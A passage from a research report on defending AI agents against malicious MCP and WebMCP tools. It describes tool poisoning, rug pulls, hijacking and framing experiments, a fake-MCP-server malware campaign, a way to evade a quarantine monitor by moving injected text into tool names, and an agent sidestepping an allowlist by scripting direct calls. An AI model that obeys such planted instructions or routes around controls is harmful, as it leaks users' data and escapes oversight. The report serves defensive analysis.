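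Each client decides whose hints to trust. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged in March 2026 that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. They also reported that no client showed the hints to users when asking them to approve a call. The specification does recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the client show the call's inputs before sending them.

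### Tool poisoning, look-alikes and rug pulls

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or another part of its definition. For instance, a calculator's description might include an instruction for the model to read a file of passwords and pass the contents to the calculator in an input called "sidenote".

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tried four such attacks on seven MCP clients. Five did not check definitions for malicious instructions. Some clients asked the user to approve each call but displayed the inputs on one long line, so the user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen data. People who approve dozens of calls a day are unlikely to do that.

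The choice of client and model greatly affects which attacks succeed. In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 17 kinds of attack 15 times each on three platforms. Ordinary prompt injection never succeeded against Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5 but always succeeded against the code editor Cursor. Every platform was vulnerable to some of the other attacks, and two add-on defences stopped fewer than 30% of attacks on average. Newer models may resist better, but a developer would have to test them with the actual client.

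An attacker can also copy a tool that people already trust. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical malicious document scanner with the same name, description and claimed publisher as a genuine one, so neither the user nor the model can tell them apart. The paper's term "tool poisoning" also covers this kind of impersonation. MCP requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so two servers can both offer a tool called "search". The specification therefore recommends that clients add a server identifier to each tool name, but warns them not to use the server's own name, which may not be unique either.

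Sometimes an attacker can take over the genuine listing. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that some registries (public catalogues of servers) link to code on other sites such as GitHub and do not keep checking who owns it. If the owner deletes or renames an account, an attacker may be able to claim the old name and put their own code at the link. Some listings also included the owner's access token by mistake, which would let an attacker edit the original code.

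In a rug pull, a tool becomes malicious after the user has approved it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a tool that sets a new desktop wallpaper every day. Weeks after approval, its provider changes the code so that it searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads it. The name and version number stay the same, so the client does not ask for approval again.

*MCP-38* (2026) lists several versions of this attack. The provider can replace the description, redirect the client to a different server, change the code behind an unchanged description, or make many small changes that each look harmless. An attacker can also tamper with a program the tool depends on, in which case the provider may be a victim too.

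### How often servers are poisoned or changed

Estimates of how many servers contain poisoned definitions vary widely. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned source code for servers in the official MCP registry. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers found on the internet. Huang and colleagues also report results from Hasan and colleagues' earlier study of open-source servers.

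| Study | Servers examined | Signs of tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 from the official registry | None |
| Li and Gao | Servers from four of the six registries studied | 18 servers with suspicious descriptions |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | 5.5% of servers |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers | 47 findings |

The differences are probably due largely to the methods. Kraishan's scanner searched for typical wording, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Its result puts the rate of obvious poisoning below 0.03% at 95% confidence, but it could have missed disguised instructions. The other scanners may have raised false alarms. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that when the researchers behind a large collection of running servers checked a sample of scanner alerts by hand, fewer than half were confirmed.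 None of these rates is a safe estimate of the risk from the next server an agent encounters.

Carelessness seems much more common than deliberate poisoning. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious weakness. Most of these were open to the network without proper access controls, so a stranger might be able to use or manipulate an honest developer's tool.

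Kraishan also found that, of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 36% had changed their description and 4.2% (370) had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

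*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* summarises a shorter study by Bharti that found a lower percentage. It followed 19,099 servers for 89 days, and only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. The studies used different denominators. Kraishan's 36% excludes servers with a single version, and including them lowers it to about 15% of the whole registry over eleven months. Both studies covered the registry's short description of each server. The registry holds no definitions of individual tools, so neither study could show how often those change.

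Reviewers may need an account to see a remote server's tools. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 remote servers using data from June 2025. Only 76 were reachable, and 63 of those required a login to view their tools. A login protects a server from strangers, but it also prevents an automatic scanner from checking the tools before a company signs up.

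### What an allowlist or registry proves

An organisation can respond with an allowlist, where an administrator lists the servers and tools that agents may use. The application checks every requested call against the list before running it. Each server's entry should include its exact address or software package, since names are easy to copy.

The comparison has to happen when the model calls the tool. Li and Gao tested four applications and found that they sometimes ran a tool that was no longer on the list, because it had appeared earlier in the conversation and the model called it again. An application that only filters the list shown to the model could fail in the same way.

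If the application enforces an allowlist properly, the developer can claim that the agent calls only listed tools, even if the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. Any claim that the listed tools are safe depends instead on the quality of the review.

A registry helps administrators find servers and keep track of versions, but a listing in the official MCP registry gives little information about what a server's tools do. Kraishan examined 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions in any of them, because the registry has no field for them. Popularity is a poor substitute for this information, since a server's number of GitHub stars was almost unrelated to the number of weaknesses in its code.

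### What pinning proves

Pinning means recording the exact version of an approved tool definition and refusing it if it later changes. The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing a single letter in the data produces a completely different hash. The process has four steps:

1. A reviewer reads the tool's full definition, including the description, the input format and the hints.
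2. The client arranges the definition in a standard form, so that harmless differences in spacing or order have no effect, and calculates its hash.
3. The client stores this hash with the approval.
4. Whenever the client receives the definition again, it recalculates the hash. If the two hashes differ, the client blocks the tool until somebody reviews the change.

Write *d*₀ for the approved definition, *d*ₜ for the definition at a later time *t*, and *H* for the hash function. With a secure hash function, it is practically impossible to find two different definitions with the same hash. The client can therefore conclude:

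if *H*(*d*ₜ) = *H*(*d*₀), then *d*ₜ = *d*₀

A tool's effects also depend on its code *c*ₜ, which does not appear in this formula. Suppose the library from the earlier examples pins a tool that fetches book reviews from another company's server, and the company later starts selling a record of every title the agent looks up. The tool's definition has not changed since the library approved it, so the hashes match and the client allows every call.

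Pinning works better for software that the organisation runs itself, because the client can check the hash of the program as well as its definition. Even then, the program may download other software without pinning its version. Kraishan found this weakness in about 3% of the scanned servers. A program can also fetch new instructions while it runs, as money-radar did.

Kraishan recommends that clients pin the program and the server's address when the user first connects, then report any change. This approach, known as trust on first use, catches later changes but accepts whatever was there at the start, even if it was malicious.

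Organisations also need a schedule for rechecking definitions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) recommends tying each approval to the exact content and periodically checking every server. It found that concentrating on servers that have changed before leaves too many changed descriptions unchecked, even though the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes in Bharti's study.

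### What a signed definition adds

A hash shows that a definition has not changed since approval, but not who wrote it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed as an extension to MCP, adds digital signatures and version numbers:

1. The tool's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which clients obtain from a source they trust.
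2. The provider writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions that the tool needs, then signs the whole definition with the private key.
3. The client checks the signature with the public key. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or wrong.
4. The user approves the tool and its permissions, and the client stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
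5. If a new version arrives later, the client asks for approval again. It also asks if the content has changed while the version number has stayed the same.

This would stop the fake document scanner, because its maker could not sign as the genuine company without stealing that company's key. The maker could still sign under another name, so the protection depends on how clients decide which keys belong to which companies and whether they accept unknown publishers.

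Bhatt and colleagues also argue that ETDI can reveal changes on a remote server. The signed definition can include a hash of the tool's interface contract, which lists the requests the server accepts and the form of its replies. If the contract changes, so does the hash, and the provider has to issue a new version.

But the contract does not describe everything the code does. The wallpaper tool could keep accepting the same requests and returning the same pictures while also copying documents. If its provider left the contract unchanged, no signature check would fail. Restricting which files the tool can read would stop the theft. ETDI provides a way to specify such permissions, but for a tool with direct access to the user's computer, the operating system or a sandbox would have to enforce them.

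The defences establish quite different things:

| Defence | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Review or scan | Nobody found a problem in the version examined | Missed attacks and later changes |
| Allowlist enforced at each call | The agent calls only listed tools | Whether those tools are safe |
| Registry listing | Somebody published a server under this name | What its tools do and whether it has changed hands |
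| Pinned definition | The text is identical to the approved text | Changes to the code |
| Pinned program | The code on the organisation's computer is identical to the approved code | Anything that it downloads or fetches while running |
| Signed definition (ETDI) | The holder of a certain key issued this version | Whether the provider is honest and the code matches the definition |

For a tool that runs on the organisation's own computers, these defences together can support the fairly strong claim that the agent is using the same program a reviewer examined. For a remote tool, the developer can usually claim only that the provider and the tool's description have not changed. Any claim about what the tool does with data rests on trust in the provider, perhaps backed by a contract or an outside audit.

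### Malware that runs before the first tool call

All the checks on definitions depend on the agent being able to request a tool list safely. If a server runs on the user's computer, the client has to start the program before it can request the list. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (December 2026) reports how attackers exploited this.

The security firm Apiiro found malicious servers disguised as helpers for two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. A user had to download one from GitHub and connect it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. As soon as the agent started the server on a Windows computer, a hidden task began. In Apiiro's test, the task downloaded more malware after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool.

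One component monitored the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the attackers' own. The 23 addresses built into the component had received about $49,900 by mid-November, though Apiiro could not say how much came from victims.

The attack did not involve prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hidden instruction would not have stopped it. An approval prompt for each tool call would have come too late. Pinning the tool definitions would not have helped either, because the attack could have succeeded even if they were accurate.

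The attackers had also made the servers look popular. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories that Apiiro examined, 1,222 appeared to be fake.

An allowlist would have blocked these servers if it controlled which programs the agent's software could start. A safety case should therefore treat starting a local server as a separate action with its own evidence. A reviewer who needs to run an unfamiliar server to see its tools should do so on an isolated computer without passwords or private files.

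### Whether to give up discovery during a task

A strict allowlist with pinned definitions gives the developer a known list of actions again, but the agent can no longer use unfamiliar tools that it finds during a task.

One reason to accept this is that if an agent cannot finish a job because it lacks a tool, the user notices and can ask for the tool. If the agent adopts a malicious tool, the job may finish normally while somebody copies the user's files. The available scanners are also too unreliable to be the only check on new tools for an agent that handles private data or money.

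An allowlist also gives up less than it might seem to. *MCP*, the post on Cursor's forum, describes three situations in which a server adds tools during a session:

- The server first shows a single tool that lists its capabilities, and adds the others on request.
- The server shows personal tools only after the user logs in.
- The server recognises the type of software project and adds tools that suit it.

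In all three, the server's developer has usually written the tools in advance. A reviewer could obtain the full set, approve and pin it, and let the agent load each tool when it becomes relevant. The agent still has the benefit of a short tool list, and only unreviewed tools are unavailable to it.

Strict allowlists are hardest to justify for general-purpose agents. A company that processes invoices can probably list the tools it needs, but an assistant that books travel or compares products may deal with thousands of businesses, each with its own tools, and no reviewer can approve them all beforehand. The problem is greater with WebMCP, where the tools come from whichever web page the agent visits.

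The list also takes work to maintain. If Bharti's 8.6% applies, an organisation with 50 servers could expect about four of their registry descriptions to change in three months. That seems manageable, but individual tool definitions may change more often, and an administrator who must approve many harmless edits may stop reading them. Delaying every update is also risky, because some updates fix security flaws.

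Finally, an allowlist can lead the agent to use a workaround that is harder to monitor than the tool it blocks. An agent that cannot use a new calendar tool may still be able to write a script that contacts the calendar service directly, if it has access to a command line and the internet. The script lacks the registered tool's name, stated purpose and defined set of inputs, which would have made its calls easier to monitor. An allowlist therefore restricts the agent only if the approved tools, such as the command line, are also limited in what they can do.

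The choice depends largely on how often a task needs a tool nobody foresaw, which none of these studies measured. For an agent with a narrow job and access to sensitive data, a strict allowlist seems clearly worth the loss of those tools. The library has little reason to let its agent adopt strangers' tools while it has borrowers' records open. For an agent that works across the open web, an allowlist either removes much of the agent's value or grows so long that the reviews become superficial.

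Some organisations could let the agent search for tools without using them. When the agent finds a promising one, it submits a request and continues with the tools it has. A reviewer then decides whether to add the tool for later tasks, or an automatic test decides if the tool belongs to a narrow category that the organisation has approved in advance. This approach would suit a recurring task such as a weekly report better than an urgent one such as a last-minute booking.

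## WebMCP: web pages that register tools during a task

An administrator can review an MCP server before an agent connects to it. With WebMCP, a draft interface that lets websites offer tools to agents, the available tools depend on which page the agent has open. An agent can only find out whether a site has tools by visiting it (Chrome, 2026). A general-purpose browsing agent may therefore have to judge a tool within seconds of first seeing it.

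### How a page offers a tool

Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, describe the version that Chrome is testing:

1. A script on the page registers a tool by giving the browser a name, a description, an input format and the code to run.
2. The agent asks the browser for the current list. Each entry includes the tool's origin, which is the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as https://example.com.
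3. The agent chooses a tool and supplies the inputs.
4. The browser runs the tool's code inside the page, where it can use the visitor's logged-in session, and returns the result to the agent.
5. The page can withdraw the tool at any time. The browser then signals that the list has changed.

For example, a shop could offer a tool called "get_order_status" with a single input for the period to search. The agent would no longer have to work out which buttons lead to the order history.

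Legitimate pages also change their tool lists often, so a change is weak evidence of an attack. Three popular toolkits for building websites have experimental support for tools that exist only while a certain part of the page is active. A checkout tool, for example, might appear only once the cart has something in it.

### Who uses it

The WebMCP specification is a draft from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, and is not on the W3C's standards track. Chrome is running an origin trial of WebMCP, a time-limited test in which websites can sign up to use an experimental feature. *Intent to Experiment* (Chromestatus, 2026) lists Chrome versions 149 to 156 for the trial and estimates that WebMCP will ship in version 157. It leaves protection against prompt injection to the agents.

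According to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's status table, Microsoft's Edge also had a trial in November 2026, Brave's assistant Leo had experimental support, and the ChatGPT desktop app supported WebMCP. The table listed Firefox's and Safari's positions as under discussion. In May, Chrome's *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) said that Gemini in Chrome would support WebMCP soon.

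Some sites get their tools from another company. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that Shopify put ten tools on every shop that uses its standard Liquid system. One takes the shopper to the checkout but does not complete the purchase. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, can insert a script that registers tools without changing the site's own code. A reviewer who trusts a shop may therefore be relying on tools that the shop's owner did not write.

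The interface is still changing. In *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, Nabors (2026) describes how the group removed two functions in March and weeks later replaced the method for withdrawing tools. Test results for one version of the draft may not apply to the next.

### What a page's own labels prove

A page can attach three safety labels to a tool:

- *Read-only* means that the tool changes nothing.
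- *Consequential* means that it does something significant or irreversible, such as booking a flight.
- *Untrusted content* means that its results may include text from other people, such as customer reviews.

All three are off by default, so a WebMCP tool that transfers money counts as inconsequential unless the page marks it otherwise, whereas an MCP client should assume that a tool without hints may be destructive. Chrome for Developers partly makes up for WebMCP's defaults by advising agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly indicates otherwise. But a dishonest page can avoid this precaution by adding the label.

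A safety case can rely on a label only to the extent that a dishonest page has no reason to set it falsely. Such a page gains little by marking its tool as consequential, because the agent will probably ask the user for confirmation. It gains much more from "read-only". Suppose that one tool in 300 is hostile, that every hostile tool claims to be read-only, and that 60% of honest tools make the same claim truthfully. Then:

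P(hostile | "read-only") = 1 / (1 + 0.6 × 299) ≈ 1/180

In this example, a tool with the reassuring label is more likely to be hostile than a tool picked at random.

A developer can avoid this problem by letting labels add precautions but never remove them. The agent would ask for confirmation before using a tool labeled as consequential, but it would not skip any check because a tool was labeled read-only. The safety argument then holds even if every label is false. The drawback is that the agent would interrupt users more often on sites with accurate labels than if it trusted those labels.

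Like MCP's hints, a read-only label does not indicate what information the tool discloses, even when the label is accurate. Chrome (2026) warns websites that a tool such as "getFavoriteProducts" can reveal information about the user.

By default, a document from another origin cannot see a page's tools, even if one page is embedded in the other. The page can name exceptions, but those sites must still request tools from its origin. This restriction protects the site and its users from other websites, but it doesn't protect the agent from the page. It also doesn't separate the scripts within a page, because the browser treats the advertising and analytics code that many sites load as belonging to the site's own origin.

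Existing agents differ in how much they trust the labels. Chrome's example extension always trusts them, to show developers what the labels do. The browser-control program agent-browser marks all names, descriptions, labels and results from a page as untrusted. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that users can see whether a tool reads information or makes changes, but that ChatGPT also reviews each call. Text from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions.

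### An experiment with hostile scripts

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what happens when a script changes the tools that an agent sees, which they call mid-session tool injection. Their assumed attacker controls one outside script on an otherwise honest site, such as an advertising component. They gave agents four tasks, each of which needed three tools in a fixed order:

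- find an article about AI safety and save it to a knowledge base;
- fetch the week's sales data, write a report and email it to managers;
- inspect a shopping cart, apply a coupon and check out;
- check the version of a graphics driver, then download and install an update.

The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack succeeded if the agent called the hostile tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

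The attacks fell into two broad classes. In tool hijacking, the script puts a hostile tool in the place of a genuine one with the same name. In tool framing, it adds a hostile tool that looks like a normal part of the job. The researchers also tried a combination of the two. The averages across all models and tasks were:

| Attack | Attack success | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking: replace a genuine tool | 94% | 18% |
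| Hijacking: register the name first | 100% | 17% |
| Framing: misleading description | 59% | 81% |
| Framing: misleading text in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combined attack | 61% | 85% |

Hijacking usually stopped the task at its first step, which a user might notice. Lee and colleagues point out that this happened because of how they built the hostile tool. A real attacker could return a plausible answer so that the agent carried on.

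Most agents completed their task despite the framing attacks. In the combined attack, the two rates imply that the agent both finished the job and gave data to the attacker in at least 61% + 85% − 100% = 46% of runs. In those runs, the user would have received the expected report or order, with no error to prompt an investigation. A developer who tracks completed tasks would count these runs in favour of the agent's safety. The researchers did not test whether real users would notice anything wrong.

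Resistance to framing varied between models. Claude ignored the very long description in all 40 runs, but it misled Gemini in 72%. The ordinary misleading description worked 74% of the time on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 59% on the newer three. Hijacking worked almost as well on the newer models as on the older ones. Better judgement helps a model less when the hostile tool has exactly the name the task calls for.

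### Timing and the read-only label

Whether hijacking succeeded depended heavily on timing. In a separate test, replacing a tool before the agent started work always succeeded, but replacing it after the agent had fetched its tool list never did, even when the agent had not yet called any tools. The exact cut-off is uncertain because the main runs triggered the replacement differently.

The framing attacks instead weakened gradually the later they appeared. The misleading description succeeded in 82% of runs when it appeared before the agent had handled any sensitive data, 62% when afterwards, and 28% when just before the final action. A check at the start of the task would miss the later attempts.

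The evidence about the read-only label is mixed. In a small test that varied one part of the definition at a time, a hostile tool with only this label succeeded in 87% of runs. But the tool was called "audit_logger", which sounds like routine office work, and the comparison tool without the label had a more neutral name, so the name may have caused much of the effect. In the full set of tasks, an attack that relied on the label succeeded in only 6% of runs. The experiment does not show that the label alone is dangerous. However, when the researchers combined it with a misleading description in the small test, all three models called the hostile tool every time.

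In the agents' favour, they never called an added tool that had a neutral name and description. Agents seem to use an unfamiliar tool only if it appears related to the task.

The experiment used a script that imitates WebMCP, and the agent ran outside the browser. Attacks on Chrome's own version may work differently.

### Could a hostile script do the same harm without an agent?

A script that can replace a shop's checkout tool can usually also read the card number that a customer types into the page. Chrome for Developers similarly says that malicious content threatens browser agents with or without WebMCP.

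This objection partly applies to the experiment. In most of the four tasks, the data came from the page or was about to go into it, so a hostile script could probably have taken much of it directly. The researchers also did not test the same deception in ordinary page text, so their results cannot show how much risk WebMCP adds for an agent that already reads web pages.

An agent may have information that the page does not. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, assumes that agents can have a user's browsing history, payment details, and information from several websites at once. Browsers normally prevent a script on one site from reading another site's data, but if an agent has just read the user's email, a hostile tool can list the email's contents as an input, and the agent may supply them.

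An agent can also carry an attacker's instructions from one page to another. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the same research team had a tool return a hidden instruction to make a bank transfer. The agent then moved to a second page. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Removing the tool when the page changed lowered this only to 70%, because the instruction was still in the agent's conversation.

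The objection is therefore a reason not to blame WebMCP for every attack on a page. The agent's safety case must still address the risk, because it has to cover harm through any channel.

### Binding a tool to its origin

In their June experiment, Lee and colleagues recorded the origin of each tool and refused a second tool with the same name from a different origin. This reduced both kinds of hijacking to 0%.

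The experiment's software simulated the origins, however, so it could distinguish the attacker's script from the site's own. A real browser gives an advertiser's script the origin of the page that loads it, so both tools would appear to come from the shop and the rule would not block the replacement. Binding tools to origins does help when a page embeds separate sites, but the attacker's script in the experiment ran in the site's own page.

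### Freezing the list during a task

An agent could copy the tool list when it opens a page and refuse later additions or changes. The June paper recommends a milder version, in which the agent must recheck its plan after any change. The researchers did not test either approach.

Freezing the tool list would block framing attacks that arrive late, but a tool that was hostile from the start would stay on the list, and early hijacking was the most successful attack. Like pinning, freezing a tool's definition does not freeze the code behind it, which another script on the page could change.

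The agent would also need a new list for each page. ChatGPT's site tools, for example, are available only on the page that provides them. Within a page, strictly freezing the list would block the checkout tool that appears when the cart is full. Rechecking after each change seems more practical, but its value depends on how well the agent can judge the new tool.

### Ownership that the browser verifies

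In WebMCP-Phalanx, the browser keeps its own record of who registered each tool and gives the registering script a credential that other scripts cannot forge. Only a script with that credential can replace or withdraw the tool. In tests, attacks of this kind succeeded in all 20 attempts without these defences and in none with them.

This shows that the same script still controls the tool, but not that the script is trustworthy. An attacker's script receives a valid credential for any tool it registers. It can also keep a genuine tool's name by registering it first, which was the most successful attack in June.

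The second defence is a quarantine model, which reads descriptions and results but cannot call tools. A separate model with permission to act receives only the content that passes. The team compared this with labels based on the browser's records, and with a fixed rule that removes suspicious text. Out of 80 attempts each, the successful attacks were:

| Defence | Instruction in the description | Instruction in the result |
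|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Browser labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Fixed rule | 25 | 2 |
| Quarantine model | 0 | 2 |

The labels barely helped, because the hostile tools had valid credentials and so counted as trusted. The fixed rule did worse when a tool's name suited the task. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time when the name was irrelevant and 70% of the time when it sounded like an essential step. The full system had little measurable effect on task completion. Agents completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack, compared with 61 of 80 when there was no attack, a difference that could easily be chance.

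None of the 80 attempted attacks through descriptions succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. That figure covers only the fixed attacks in the test. The team also modelled an attacker who knew the quarantine model's instructions and could see which attempts worked. This attacker got 15 of 16 hostile descriptions past the defence, typically after one rewrite, by moving the misleading message into the tool's name. A safety case that cites the first result without the second would be seriously misleading.

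Lee and colleagues propose delaying all calls until the system has checked everything the agent can see about the tools, including their names. They also want browsers to identify which script registered a tool, and websites to declare which scripts they trust. These changes would address the main gap in origin binding, but the team did not test them. The team ran its browser defences as a script on the page, so the results come from an imitation of the proposed browser feature.

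### Permission manifests

A website could also publish rules for agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, modelled on the robots.txt file that tells search engines which pages to avoid. A site could forbid agents to click certain buttons, limit them to ten posts an hour or require a person's approval before they follow a link. The software that operates the browser can enforce these rules whatever the model outputs. Broader guidelines, such as a ban on unsolicited messages, work only if the model follows them.

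The manifest mainly protects websites from agents. A hostile site can write a permissive one, and Marro and colleagues advise agents to treat its guidelines as untrusted because they could contain a prompt injection. As with labels, an agent can safely let a manifest restrict it further, but it should not treat one as permission to do something it would otherwise refuse.

Manifests could be more useful if they listed a site's genuine tools and the scripts allowed to register them, but the proposed format has no such list. It also lets a link in an individual page override the site's main file, and a hostile script might be able to insert that link. The list would therefore have to come from a source that scripts on the page cannot change.

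### Limiting what a page's tools receive

The other defence in the June experiment was software that intercepted every call to a third-party tool and restricted the inputs the tool could receive. It worked without the model having to recognise a hostile tool. The success rates of the framing attacks and the combined attack fell to 0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In most attempts the agent still called the hostile tool, but no data reached the attacker.

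This test also relied on simulated origins to identify third-party tools. An agent could instead restrict every tool on every page, but some tools need personal data, such as an address for a delivery. The agent would then have to determine what the user wants to share with that site. ChatGPT asks the user to verify any request from a site tool for information from outside the current page.

Suppose the library's agent opens a book-review site that offers a tool called "find_reviews". Its inputs are a title and, "for better results", the borrower's reading history. If the library's software never passes loan records to a web page's tools, this tool won't receive the history even if its description leads the model to send it. The library can claim that web page tools won't receive loan records, including tools that do not exist yet, provided its software can recognise those records after the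 model has summarised or reworded them.

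## Gemini in Chrome: checking each action before it runs

Limiting what a page's tools receive protects only the data the software can recognise. A developer can also check every action the agent proposes, whichever page or tool prompted it. Google does this in Gemini in Chrome, its browser's built-in assistant. The assistant's auto browse feature can shop, fill in forms and compare prices across websites. Google launched it on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

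### A shopping task, layer by layer

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design and illustrates it with a user who wants to buy T-shirts. The main threat is prompt injection, which could come from a hostile shop, an advert or a customer review. The task goes roughly as follows:

1. The planner, a Gemini model, reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the cart. Google trains the planner to resist known attacks, but Parker still considers it inherently vulnerable because it reads untrusted pages.
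2. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a summary of the action and decides whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.
3. If the planner wants to open another website, a gate decides whether that site is relevant to the task. A variant of the critic makes this decision too.
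4. A classifier scans each page for prompt injection while the planner works. It can stop actions that stem from content it has flagged.
5. At the payment page, the agent pauses and asks the user to complete the purchase.

The critic never receives the raw page, so an instruction hidden there cannot reach it directly. Parker credits part of this idea to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that applies fixed rules to the flow of data.

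In the full design, the gate keeps two lists of sites for each session. The agent can read *read-only* sites, and it can also click and type on *read-writable* ones. If an advert embedded in the shop's page comes from a site on neither list, the browser does not pass it to the model.

The first release had a simpler gate that tracked only the read-writable list. With one list, Chrome could not both limit which sites the agent read and stop it from acting on some of those sites. A safety case for that version could not rely on the full separation that Parker describes.

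### What has changed since the first release

Google has not clearly announced that the second list is in use. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August post for business customers, Berschadski (2026) describes the critic, the limits on sites and the human approvals much as Parker did, but does not distinguish read-only sites from writable ones. A cautious developer should assume that the simpler gate is still in place.

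Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* now includes starting a task among the steps that need confirmation. An earlier version of Google's list did not. Companies can also apply their data-loss rules to the agent, so an employee who isn't allowed to export a file cannot have the agent do it.

Since July 2026, Google's assistant Gemini Spark has been able to work through Chrome with the user's signed-in accounts (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). Spark can also use a remote browser, which does not share the user's logged-in sessions and has to stop when a site asks for a login. A successful attack would therefore do much less harm in the remote browser.

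But if a user stops Spark from browsing in Chrome's side panel, Spark may continue the task in the remote browser or with a different tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press stop in Spark's own text box. A safety case that relies on users interrupting the agent should specify which stop button users need to press.

### Fixed rules and model judgements

Some of Chrome's layers apply a rule that gives the same answer every time, while others depend on a model's judgement. They support different kinds of claim:

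| Layer | Who or what decides | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses written by the model | Fixed rule: only known, public addresses | The agent cannot leak data by putting it in a newly invented address |
| Saved passwords | Fixed rule: the password manager signs in, and only with permission | The model cannot reveal a saved password that it never receives |
| Banking, medical and similar sites | Fixed list | The agent asks before it opens a listed site |
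| Limits on sites | A model chooses the sites and the browser enforces the choice | The agent acts only on sites that the gate has admitted |
| Alignment critic | Model | The critic rejected a certain share of bad actions in a test |
| Pause before purchases and messages | Largely a model | The agent paused in a certain share of test cases |
| Page classifier | Model | The classifier detected a certain share of test attacks |

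Even the fixed rules have gaps. The model cannot reveal a saved password, but it can misuse an account after the password manager has signed in. The fixed check for sensitive sites would not run on a new bank's site if the bank is missing from the list.

### Why a limit on destinations covers unlisted actions

Write *W* for the set of sites where the agent may act, and *s*(*a*) for the site where action *a* takes place. The browser carries out an action only if its site is in the set:

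*a* runs only if *s*(*a*) ∈ *W*

If the browser enforces this rule correctly, no action can take place on a site outside *W*. This holds for clicks, forms and tools that the site added a minute ago, because the browser needs to check only where the action happens. A developer with an open tool list needs this kind of claim.

The critic has to judge what an action means. Its developers can collect attacks and measure how many it rejects, but the result applies only to similar attacks. If an unfamiliar tool's code does not match its description, the critic may approve an action whose summary looks harmless.

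In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues on similar grounds that developers should enforce safety limits in code and build specialised agents instead of general ones. Vardanyan, who founded a browser-agent company, considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking and company systems.

The limit on destinations leaves three gaps. A model still chooses the sites, so an attacker may get the planner to request a hostile site that seems relevant. The rule also doesn't control what the agent does on an admitted site, where it could order fifty shirts instead of one. Finally, if the agent has read the user's email during the task, a hidden instruction on the shop's page could make it paste an email into the shop's contact form, which the rule permits because the shop is in *W*.

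The third gap concerns tools outside the browser. Chrome divides calls to these tools into reads and writes and checks whether each call is appropriate for the task. But a tool called "send_report" may set the recipient in its own code, where the browser cannot check it. The claim about *W* covers such a tool only if something else controls where it can send data.

### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

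Google tests Chrome's defences with automatically generated hostile sites and uses the attack success rate to guide improvements, but Parker does not give the rate. Anthropic publishes more figures, but they are for its own Claude models and do not measure how well Gemini resists attacks.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injection attacks had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's July 2026 system card also shows that resistance to prompt injection improved more over the previous model than any other area of agent safety. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an April system card, reports one successful attack in 148 against Claude Mythos Preview without extra safeguards.

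These figures are far better than those from a few months earlier. In February, VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, a related but broader task. Anthropic's older browser test, for Claude Opus 4.5, used an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach based on earlier results.

| Model and setting | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
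| Mythos Preview, browser | 148 cases, no safeguards | 0.7% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
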